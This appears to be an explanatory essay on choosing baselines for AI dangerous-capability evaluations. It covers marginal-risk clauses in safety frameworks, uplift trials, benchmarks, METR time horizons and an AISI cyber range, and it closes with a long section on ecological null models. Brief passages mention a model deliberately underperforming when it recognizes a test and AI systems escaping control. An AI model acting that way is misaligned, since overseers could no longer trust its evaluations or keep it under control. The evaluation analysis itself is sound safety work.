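Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that commitment. It now promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do, but presents many stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts with less strict safeguards and commits to stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

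This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. A lack of evidence left the strict safeguards in place under the old rule, but leaves the lower level in place under the new one. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor commitments apply, but says it may pause development or deployment even when they don't.

The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on marginal risk without saying so. If Anthropic thinks that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other AI systems pose risks anyway, its report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much weight the comparison carried, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps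 oversee the company, must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure when that measure is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost.

Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favorably. They argue that keeping the old promise and its exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. That is a fair point, but the incentive remains because a small marginal risk can still justify a release.

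The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies comply with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing comparisons with open models when companies decide how well to protect a model from theft. As of October 2025, it was less clear whether companies could also use competitors as a reference for safety measures, such as those against misuse.

### What a company would need to know about its rivals

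Before a company can lower its safeguards without raising total risk, Williams and colleagues argue, it has to establish three things.

1. The competitor's model really has crossed the capability threshold.
2. Its safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies struggle with the first of these even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, they would have to rely largely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or impossible to compare with their own.

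Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Developers keep some of them secret, and testing a model's responses may not reveal measures the developer took before release. Two developers can also get equally good protection from different methods. Companies have a motive to underestimate their rivals' safeguards, because finding them weaker would let the companies spend less money and time on their own.

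The frameworks are little help with the third condition. OpenAI wrote of a "meaningful" increase in risk and Anthropic of a "small" one, and neither gave a number. If a company judged each of the three conditions correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only about half the time.

Williams and colleagues also object that the practice could erode safety standards even if every assessment were correct. One irresponsible company could set the standard for the others, which would lower their safeguards to stay competitive. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival limits this decline, but only slightly if the rival has almost no safeguards. Standards could also slip gradually, through many small reductions that each look justified.

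### When a dangerous model is already available

On the other hand, if anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, blocking dangerous requests on one more model may prevent very little harm. The safeguards still take effort to maintain and sometimes block legitimate users such as biologists. A company might do more for safety by putting that effort elsewhere.

How well this works for deliberate misuse depends on whether attackers would actually use the other model. Suppose that they succeed 60% of the time with an unprotected model and 30% of the time with a protected one. A rival's model is unprotected, and a share *s* of attackers would use it if they could not get what they wanted from the company's own model. If the company removes its protection, the overall success rate rises by

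$$(1 - s) \times (60 - 30) \text{ points}$$

If every attacker would have used the rival's model, the rise is zero and the defense is completely right. If 80% would have, the rise is 6 points, which exceeds the 5-point limit from the earlier example. The rise stays under that limit only if more than five in six attackers would have used the rival's model. Some attackers may not know about that model or what it can do. Others may lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model, although Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases.

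Attackers can also use both models. If they succeed 70% of the time with two unprotected models that have different strengths, removing the company's protection adds 10 percentage points even when every attacker already uses the rival's model. Williams and colleagues think combining models probably brings some extra benefit, citing *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues.

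The defense fails almost entirely for accidents, because their number depends on how many people use a model. Imagine that a chatbot without certain safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. A rival that lacks these safeguards and has 100 million users would harm 1,000 people. If a company with 300 million other users then dropped the same safeguards, it would harm 3,000 more, as many as if the rival had kept its safeguards.

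Loss of control over AI systems is similar when the risk from each system is small. Williams and colleagues note that a second system with a 1% chance of escaping control could double the probability that at least one escapes, and that several escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

The argument is therefore strongest for deliberate misuse when a well-known open-weight model is just as capable and easy to run. It is weaker when the rival's model is closed, because the rival can still add safeguards later. If the rival does so, a company that relaxed its own protections in response to the rival's model should restore them, but the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks did not require this.

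### Using a past date as a record

Results recorded in 2023 can still serve as a baseline if the researchers kept the tasks, answers and scoring rules, even though nobody can now fully re-create the search results, habits and software of that year.

Suppose that 15% of participants succeeded in 2023 with the web alone. Today, similar people succeed 20% of the time on a restricted internet and 60% of the time with a new model. The rise since 2023 has two parts:

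$$60 - 15 = (60 - 20) + (20 - 15) = 40 + 5 \text{ points}$$

Today the model adds 40 points. The other 5 are the change in results without direct AI use, which could come from new videos and papers, AI-written web pages, or differences between the two groups of participants. The record isn't enough to separate these causes, but it shows that people can do more than they could in 2023.

Researchers who saved a 2023 model's weights can run that model again, so they can still make part of a comparison with "the best AI models as of 2023". To guard against changes in how strictly graders score, they can mix old answers with new ones and have the same experts grade both without knowing which are which. However, a task invented in 2026 has no score from 2023.

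The control group in Active Site's laboratory trial is already a record of this kind for 2025. Its success rate of 6.6% is based on only 76 people, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%. Later teams can test more people with newer models, but they can't add anyone to the 2025 group, so any comparison with that year will keep this uncertainty.

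## Baselines for AI systems tested without a human user

Many dangerous-capability evaluations have no participants and no control group. The model answers questions or works through a task by itself, and evaluators compare its score with an outside reference. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the practices of eight developers and found that automatically graded question sets, usually called benchmarks, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

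Cost is a large part of the reason evaluators test AI systems without a human user. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large uplift trial costs millions. Evaluators can also rerun a benchmark on every new model. But a score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing, an ordinary computer program or a trained person would score.

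### Guessing and existing software

A model that knows nothing about a subject still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score *s* is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A score of 62.5% therefore suggests that the model knows half of the answers.

Luck matters more on short tests. A score of 28% would be clearly better than guessing on the 1,273 biology questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a common test of hazardous knowledge, but on 100 questions it could easily be chance. Beating the guessing rate shows that the model has learned something relevant, which may be knowledge of biology or just a pattern in how people write wrong answers. A score well below the guessing rate usually means that the model refused questions or had enough knowledge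 to avoid the right answers.

Existing software is a more demanding baseline, and evaluators could use it more often. Ho and Berg describe a benchmark that takes published laboratory protocols, inserts errors and asks the model to find them. They point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Anyone who had both versions could find the errors with a program that compares documents, so a high score is weak evidence of added danger.

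A model that outperforms a software baseline can do something the software can't do on its own, but it may still do worse than a skilled person using that software. A language model that performs worse than a specialized design program could still add risk by operating the program for someone who doesn't know how to use it.

### Experts' scores and the Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known expert baseline in biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, on which novices with AI outscored experts in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work and were designed to be impossible to answer by searching the web. Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, outscored 94% of them.

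This shows that o3 could answer many practical questions that specialists get wrong, which is better evidence of dangerous knowledge than a high score on textbook questions. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody used the model. Suppose that novices score *n* alone, that the model scores *m*, and that novices adopt the model's answer on a random share *d* of the questions. Then their uplift is

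$$\left[d\,m + (1-d)\,n\right] - n = d\,(m - n)$$

This formula does not include the experts' score, so the novices' 23-point uplift in Zhang and colleagues' trial would have been the same if the virologists had averaged 60%.

The experts' score also understates what they can do at work. A virologist whose cell cultures are dying can run another test, ask a colleague and try again next week, but can do none of this in a written test. A model that beats virologists on written questions may therefore still be unable to replace them in a laboratory. Ho and Berg add that skeptics of AI-assisted bioweapons mostly doubt that novices could acquire the hands-on skill and the equipment, and question sets barely test either.

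Low scores are easier to interpret. If a model can't answer basic questions about a procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through it. SecureBio calls this rule-out evidence, and warns that this evidence is only as strong as the effort to get the model's best performance. Better tools, extra training or more careful prompting can raise a score, and a model might deliberately underperform if it recognizes a test. Wrongly ruling out a catastrophic capability is also far worse than a false alarm.

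The experts' score of 22.1% applies only to the complete test. Reflection gave its Beam model the 107 of 279 questions that don't require images and compared the result with the experts' 21.1% on those same questions. The difference between the two expert scores is small here, but it could be large on a test where people find questions with images much easier than text-only ones.

### Making human baselines reliable

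Claims of "superhuman" performance often rest on weak human data. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and found that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure performance differences reliably. They recommend treating a human baseline as a study in its own right, with standards for designing, conducting and reporting it, and offer the checklist for all three stages.

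If ten experts score an average of 22%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the average for all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 31%. A model that scores 28% has beaten the average of these ten but hasn't clearly beaten the average for all such experts.

In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues recommend stating how many people took the test, what qualifications and resources they had, how the evaluators recruited them, and how the human version of the test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few.

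Time and tools are probably the first things to check. Two people with the same degree are different baselines if one has 20 minutes per question and the other has a day.

### After models pass the experts

On most public biology benchmarks, models scored below experts in early 2023 and above them by mid-2025. Once models outscore experts, an expert baseline is of little further use because it can't show whether a model is slightly or far better than they are.

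Evaluators can write harder questions. The newer Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which Reflection also used, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. SecureBio notes that evaluators can keep a continuous record of models' progress by running some models on both the old test and the new one. However, that record doesn't measure what people can do with the models.

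A better replacement would connect test scores to the results of uplift trials. SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", like the immune measurements that researchers use to predict whether a vaccine will protect people. If participants in a laboratory trial kept failing because the model recommended the wrong materials, evaluators could write questions about choosing materials and check whether newer models get them right. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical method in which evaluators predict uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying.

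The idea is good, but there isn't enough data for it yet. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public studies has only nine uplift ratios, from five studies with different tasks. A formula with several weights could fit those nine by chance and still predict a tenth badly. The most useful data would come from running several models through the same trial. Anthropic did this with a task about reconstructing a virus, and the uplift ratios were 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5.

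### The time skilled people need

Another approach is to measure each task by how long it takes a person. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. In a simple version, a model with a horizon of *h* completes a task that takes people time *t* with probability

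$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* this is one half. If *β* is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long.

METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

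The human times behind such numbers are rougher than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026) explains in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR's original analysis averages the times of the people who succeeded, and uses a rule-of-thumb estimate for tasks where nobody did. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If ten people try a task, and four finish in six hours each while six give up after ten hours each, the recorded time is 6 hours. But the group spent 84 hours to get four successes, or 21 hours per success.

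ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a model can do today. However, the trend could also be affected if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which has not been tested, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest.

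The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

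AI agents' success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human sample is small and unrepresentative and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledged in its original paper that all of the tasks can be scored by a computer, that none involve other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Its November update added tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America reports that one of these asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

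A model with a long time horizon can often do work that would take a skilled person days, at least when success is easy to check. How much this adds to what a user can do depends on the user's skill. Handing a 20-hour task to the model saves a professional hacker up to 20 hours, but it adds much more to the abilities of a novice who could never have finished the task alone.

### A network without defenders

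Evaluators can also distort a comparison by making the task easier than its real equivalent. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, whose designers had not planted a way to break in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started with standard hacking tools and no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research.

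GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended company's for two reasons. Its computers had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

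A real attack has to get past all of these obstacles. Roughly,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{gets in}) \times P(\text{takes over} \mid \text{inside, unopposed}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it})$$

Zero Energy tested the middle term. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. But if an attacker had a 30% chance of getting in and a 40% chance of avoiding the security team (both figures are invented), even a middle term of 100% would give an overall chance of 12%. The terms also aren't fully independent, because a model that has to stay hidden may need slower methods that fail more often.

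Testing from inside a network is still useful because attackers sometimes get in by other means, such as a stolen password. In the next version, AISI plans to start tests both inside and outside the network. The difference between the two results will show how much the outer systems hinder an attacker.

The lack of defenders matters less when comparing the newer models with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also faced no security team. The jump from no successes to consistent success is strong evidence that the newer models are much more capable. Whether the simulation is easier to attack than a real network depends on the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the National Cyber Security Centre's view that the simulation may be more secure than many company networks, though the centre also cautions that the test is not evidence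 that a model could evade a capable security team.

Human baselines need the same simplifications as the test. AISI estimated that an earlier, weaker network would take people around 20 hours. That network had no active defenders and, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports, no penalty for setting off alarms. Comparing a model's time on that network with the time professionals take to attack a defended company would make the model look better than it is.

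Limits on the model can distort the comparison in the other direction. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens when it estimated time horizons for hacking in February 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Under the earlier cap, a typical run would have stopped about 3% of the way through, and the model would probably have scored zero.

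### Human alone, AI alone, and both together

An ordinary uplift trial compares people with and without the AI but doesn't test the AI alone, while a benchmark tests only the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing three conditions on the same tasks: people with their usual tools but no AI, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The uplift is the difference between people's results with and without the AI. Comparing people with the AI to the AI alone shows whether the user contributed anything.

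In the invented results below, uplift is the same in every row.

| Case | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Uplift | Human with AI, minus AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does the task | 20% | 60% | 60% | 40 points | 0 points |
| The user and the model need each other | 20% | 30% | 60% | 40 points | 30 points |
| The user gets in the way | 20% | 75% | 60% | 40 points | −15 points |

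A trial with only two conditions would show the same 40-point uplift in all three cases, despite important differences between them. In the first, the user may be doing little more than passing on the model's work, so one person could run many copies at once with the same success rate. In the second, a test of the model alone would show 30% and badly understate the danger. In the third, people would succeed more often if they interfered less, so the uplift could later grow to 55 points without any improvement in the model.

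A user with a model's help and the model alone may get equal scores by succeeding on different tasks, so equal scores don't prove that the user merely passed on the model's answers. To find out, researchers would have to compare the results task by task or read the conversations.

A person working with AI seems to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone less often than people tend to assume. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pools many experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI. Few of those experiments resemble an attack, so the finding is only a rough guide. Some tasks also can't be tested with AI alone. A language model without a robot can't grow cells, and its score of zero wouldn't measure how well it can advise a person who can.

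### Tasks that no unaided person would attempt

Some things an autonomous agent might do, such as trying to break into a thousand small companies in one week, have no human equivalent. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who have no human baseline to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to provide another reference point, such as expert judgments or earlier models' scores.

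The best baseline depends on why nobody would attempt the task without an agent. If the person lacks the skill, they would realistically not attack at all without one, so the correct baseline is zero and every successful attack with the agent is an addition. Zero would be wrong for a government with its own hackers, where the time and success rate of a professional team are a better baseline.

If the obstacle is cost, the fairest comparison gives people and the agent the same budget. Suppose a professional team succeeds in 80% of attempts at $3,000 each, and an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts at $200 each. With $10,000, the team can make three attempts and average 2.4 successes, while the agent can make 50 attempts and average 20. Comparing success rates would rank the agent as the smaller threat, although it would do about eight times as much damage for the same money if there are enough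 targets and each successful attack does similar damage.

METR has compared AI agents with human researchers by budget on legitimate research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, the agent is the better value. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

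METR considers the cost estimate for human work very uncertain, partly because contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Criminal work would be even harder to price, since someone acting alone may be unable to hire a skilled hacker at any hourly rate, and trying to hire one risks exposure.

If a task is beyond even an expert team, evaluators can only compare the new agent with an earlier model or a simple automated script, tested on the same task with the same budget. Either comparison can show that the new agent is more capable. To estimate the added harm, evaluators would also need to know how many people would use the agent, and against how many targets.

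## How ecologists build null models

Ecologists use null models when they need a baseline that nobody can observe. To learn whether competition determines which birds live on which islands, they would ideally compare an archipelago with an identical one where species don't compete. No such archipelago exists, so they shuffle the real records under stated constraints, and they have argued since 1979 about whether shuffling removes the effects of competition.

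*The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing* (Mingjun Zhang, 2020) traces the dispute to a 1975 study by Jared Diamond of birds on New Guinea and nearby islands, especially the Bismarck Archipelago. Diamond reported that some pairs of species never live on the same island. For example, Mackinlay's cuckoo-dove and the bar-tailed cuckoo-dove are ecologically similar and have overlapping ranges, but no island in the archipelago has both. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution because the two species alternate across the islands like black and white squares. He proposed competition for limited resources as one explanation.

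In 1979, Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff objected that some pairs of species would never share an island even if every species had colonized the islands independently. They wanted ecologists to rule out this explanation before inferring competition, and built a null model to test it. Many real patterns closely resembled the model's random ones, so they concluded that these patterns were not good evidence of competition. Diamond and Michael Gilpin answered in 1982 with seven criticisms of the model. The two camps were still publishing rebuttals in 2015. Simberloff and Collins (2010) call the range of systems that Diamond's rules describe well "highly controversial".

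### From bird records to a test

A null-model test starts with a presence-absence table, which has a row for each species and a column for each island. Each cell is 1 if the species breeds on the island and 0 if it doesn't. The ecologist then picks a statistic, a single number that summarizes the pattern. The most direct one for Diamond's claim is the number of species pairs that never share an island.

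The next step is to decide what the shuffling must preserve. Connor and Simberloff used three constraints:

1. Each island keeps its real number of species.
2. Each species keeps its real number of islands.
3. Each species can live only on islands about as rich in species as those where it really lives.

The first constraint preserves which islands are rich in species, and the second preserves which species are widespread. The third, for example, keeps birds that live only on species-poor islands off the species-rich ones.

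A computer can satisfy the first two constraints by making swaps. It looks for two species and two islands where each island has exactly one of the two species, and a different one, and makes the species trade places. This changes neither the number of species on an island nor the number of islands a species has. After many swaps the computer records the statistic, and it repeats the process until it has perhaps 1,000 shuffled tables. The P value is then

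$$P = \frac{\text{shuffled tables with } X \geq X_{\text{real}}}{\text{all shuffled tables}}$$

where *X* is the number of pairs that never share an island. A small P value means that the real archipelago has more of these pairs than the shuffling usually produces.

### Three species on four islands

Zhang illustrates such a table with an example small enough to work through by hand.

| | Island A | Island B | Island C | Island D |
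|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Species b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Species c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Species per island | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Species a, b and c each live on two islands. Species a and b share island A, and b and c share island D, but a and c share no island. Is one pair with no shared island more than chance would produce?

Suppose first that the ecologist fixes only each species' number of islands. Each species then gets two of the four islands, which can happen in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible tables. Two species never meet if one has exactly the two islands that the other lacks. For all three pairs to meet, b must avoid the one choice that would separate it from a, and c must then avoid being separated from either. With probability 1/6, b has the same islands as a, and c has only one choice to avoid. With probability 4/6, b shares one island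 with a, and c has two choices to avoid. So

$$P(\text{every pair meets}) = \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{5}{6} + \frac{4}{6} \times \frac{4}{6} = \frac{21}{36}$$

and the probability that at least one pair never meets is 15/36, or about 42%.

Now suppose that the ecologist also fixes the number of species on each island. Only islands A and D have two species, and each can hold only one pair, so at least one of the three pairs never meets. Of the 15 tables that satisfy both sets of totals (the *feasible set*), 12 have one pair that never meets and 3 have two. The probability of at least one such pair is therefore 1.

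| What the shuffling preserves | Possible tables | Average number of pairs that never meet | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands per species | 216 | 0.5 | 42% |
| Islands per species and species per island | 15 | 1.2 | 100% |
| Both totals, plus the third constraint | 6 | 1.3 | 100% |

The real table has one such pair, which is more than average under the first null model and fewer than average under the second. Connor and Simberloff's third constraint restricts the tables further. Species b really lives only on islands with two species, so the constraint puts it on A and D. That leaves one place on each island for either a or c, so they never meet in any of the six remaining tables. A test that uses all three constraints therefore can't detect anything unusual about a and c, whatever kept them apart.

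None of these results would be statistically significant in such a small table, but in larger tables the choice of constraints can determine whether a result is significant. *Null model analysis of species co-occurrence patterns* (Gotelli, 2000) analyzed 17 species of finches on 19 islands in the West Indies, where 91 of the 136 possible pairs never shared an island. Placing the records at random anywhere in the table gave an average of 71 such pairs, so the observed 91 was significantly high (P = 0.001). Keeping each species' and each island's total fixed raised the average to 89, and 91 was no longer significantly high (P = 0.24).

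### Irrelevant species

Connor and Simberloff ran their test on all the birds of an archipelago together. Diamond and Gilpin objected that competition mostly happens within *guilds*, groups of similar species that use the same resources. An archipelago has far more pairs of unrelated species than pairs of close competitors, so the unrelated pairs can hide any sign of competition. Diamond and Gilpin called this the dilution effect.

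The data behind Diamond's original rules, which became available only in 2001, show how large the effect can be. *Binary matrices and checkerboard distributions of birds in the Bismarck Archipelago* (Collins, Simberloff and Connor, 2011) used them to test 154 species on 31 of the islands. It compared the real table with 1,000 shuffled tables that kept the number of islands per species and the number of species per island fixed.

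| Pairs of species | Never share an island | Average in shuffled tables | Standard deviation | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,516 | 1,221 | 97 | 0.003 |
| Same genus | 27 | 13.2 | 3.6 | < 0.001 |

Species in the same genus are usually similar, so Collins and colleagues used genera as a stand-in for guilds. Pairs of species in the same genus had an excess of about 14, which is nearly four standard deviations and hard to attribute to chance. In the test of all pairs, the same excess would be only about a seventh of a standard deviation, so that test would almost certainly have missed competition that separated only birds of the same genus.

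The test of the whole fauna did find an excess of species pairs that never share an island, but about 281 of the 295 extra pairs came from different genera. A pigeon and an owl, for example, are unlikely to be keeping each other off islands. Including irrelevant species can therefore also produce a significant result that is only weak evidence of competition.

Simberloff's side accepted this criticism and revised its models. When Collins and colleagues repeated the analysis with four guilds that Diamond had defined, all four had significantly more separated pairs than expected. The fruit pigeons, for example, had ten such pairs, while the shuffled tables averaged fewer than one.

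Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2009), in *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species*, also looked for individual pairs of species that shared islands unusually rarely. In both archipelagos, such pairs were proportionately more common among species of the same genus than among species of different genera. If a pair lived in both archipelagos and was unusual in one, it was generally unusual in the other. This agreement is better evidence of a repeatable cause than a single count for one archipelago, though similar habitat preferences in both places could also explain it.

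The two camps came to agree that close relatives in the Bismarcks share islands less often than the usual null model predicts, but they still disagreed about how much of this pattern is due to competition.

### Competition hidden in the totals

Diamond and Gilpin's more serious objection was that competition may have shaped the totals that the null model holds fixed. A bird might live on few islands because a rival drove it off the others. If the shuffling keeps that bird on few islands, it preserves part of the effect it is meant to remove. Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this the Narcissus effect in 1984.

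A simple calculation shows when it matters. Suppose that two similar species could each live on all ten islands of an archipelago, but compete so strongly that they never share one. If the first species ends up on *r* islands and the second on *s*, and the shuffling preserves those numbers, the chance that they never meet in a shuffled table is

$$\binom{10-r}{s} \bigg/ \binom{10}{s}$$

If the rivals split the islands evenly, five each, this chance is 1 in 252, so the test flags the pair as highly unusual. If the stronger species takes nine islands and leaves one to the weaker, the chance is 1 in 10, and the test does not flag them, even though competition is just as strong. If the stronger species takes all ten islands, the weaker one disappears from the table, so the test can't be applied to the pair.

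The null model can therefore detect competition that rearranges species among islands, but it largely misses competition that makes a species rare. Finding no excess of separated pairs is weak evidence that competition has not made a species rare.

One response is to look for competition in the totals themselves. Diamond (1982), in *Effect of species pool size on species occurrence frequencies*, reasoned that if species affect one another's distributions, the share of islands a species occupies should depend on how many other species live in the archipelago. The Bismarcks, the Solomons and the New Hebrides have successively fewer bird species, so they offer a natural experiment, though a rough one because the archipelagos also differ in other ways.

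The same problem arises with birds that Diamond called *supertramps*, which live only on islands with few species and so almost automatically share no island with some birds that live on richer ones. Collins and colleagues found that when they left out species that fit their own statistical definition of a supertramp, the number of separated pairs within genera fell from 27 to 18, against an expected 12.9 (P = 0.094). Leaving out the species on Diamond and Ernst Mayr's longer list of supertramps reduced the number to 11, slightly fewer than the expected 12.2.

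Whether this means that competition explains very little depends on what confines supertramps to poor islands. They might prefer the habitats found on small islands, in which case leaving them out removes a pattern that competition didn't cause. But if competitors keep them off the rich islands, the analysis loses some of the best evidence of competition. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions alone can't settle which explanation is right.

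*The tangled link between β- and γ-diversity* (2016) argues that the Narcissus effect also weakens null-model tests of how much the mix of species varies from place to place. Ecologists still dispute whether the effect invalidates null models of competition. Dropping the constraints can create another problem, because the shuffled tables may then differ from the real one for reasons unrelated to competition.

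### Species that could never arrive

Some null models draw species from a *source pool*, a list of species that might have colonized an island, instead of shuffling the archipelago's records. If the list includes birds that could never have lived there, their absence can be mistaken for an effect of competition.

In *Neotropical land-bridge avifaunas*, Graves and Gotelli (1983) found that ecologists often drew up these lists carelessly. Some included all the birds of a country because a field guide happened to cover it. Studies of the West Indies traditionally used only West Indian species, so the pool for Grenada included the Zapata wren, which lives only in a Cuban swamp more than 2,400 km away, but excluded mainland birds from South America, less than 175 km away.

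Graves and Gotelli proposed building a separate species pool for each island. They drew a circle with a 300 km radius around the point of the island nearest the mainland, then listed every land bird species that bred within the circle, either on the mainland or on islands once connected to the mainland. This was the *total pool*. They then removed species that live only in habitats the island doesn't have, which left the *habitat pool*. For example, a cloud-forest bird would be unlikely to settle on a desert island. The table shows four of the seven islands they studied.

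| Island | Total pool | Habitat pool | Species on the island | Share of total pool | Share of habitat pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinidad | 470 | 445 | 190 | 40% | 43% |
| Margarita | 456 | 231 | 63 | 14% | 27% |
| Coiba | 513 | 348 | 64 | 12% | 18% |
| Aruba | 434 | 121 | 25 | 6% | 21% |

The choice of pool makes little difference for Trinidad, which has most of the mainland's habitats, but a large one for dry Aruba, where 313 of the 434 species in the total pool had no suitable habitat.

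Suppose a family has 70 species in Aruba's total pool, but only five could live in the island's habitats. If Aruba's 25 species were a random draw from the total pool, about four would belong to this family (70 × 25/434). A random draw from the habitat pool would include about one (5 × 25/121). Finding one species on the island would therefore look like a puzzling shortage compared with the total pool, but would be about what is expected from the habitat pool.

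Graves and Gotelli found that, with few exceptions, the mix of bird families on the seven islands looked like a random draw from the habitat pool. The habitat pool also predicted the number of species in each family better than the total pool. However, birds with large mainland ranges were disproportionately common on the islands. Even a random draw from the habitat pool gives every species the same chance of colonizing the islands, but their chances evidently differ.

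The method still requires judgment. Graves and Gotelli call the 300 km radius an arbitrary compromise, since a radius of 50 to 100 km missed many birds that live on Trinidad, while one of 500 km included many habitats that the island lacks. They also had to defend the habitat pool against the charge that it was circular, because removing every bird absent from an island would guarantee that nothing looked missing. They instead removed birds based on the habitats those birds use elsewhere, which is evidence separate from their absence on the island.

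A pool can also be too broad within a single archipelago. The Bismarcks consist of four main groups of islands, separated by barriers that many birds don't cross, but the usual shuffling can move a species from any group to any other. Collins and colleagues reran their test, restricting each species to the island groups where it occurs. The expected number of separated pairs within genera rose from 13.2 to 19.5. The observed number, 27, was still significantly higher (P = 0.008), but the excess shrank by nearly half.

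They then examined each of the 27 pairs and found a possible historical explanation, such as different colonization routes, for 21 of them. They concluded that competition convincingly explained only a few. That conclusion is reasonable for species that never reached the other island groups, but less secure for any species that reached another group and was outcompeted there, because the stricter shuffling would count its absence as part of the baseline.

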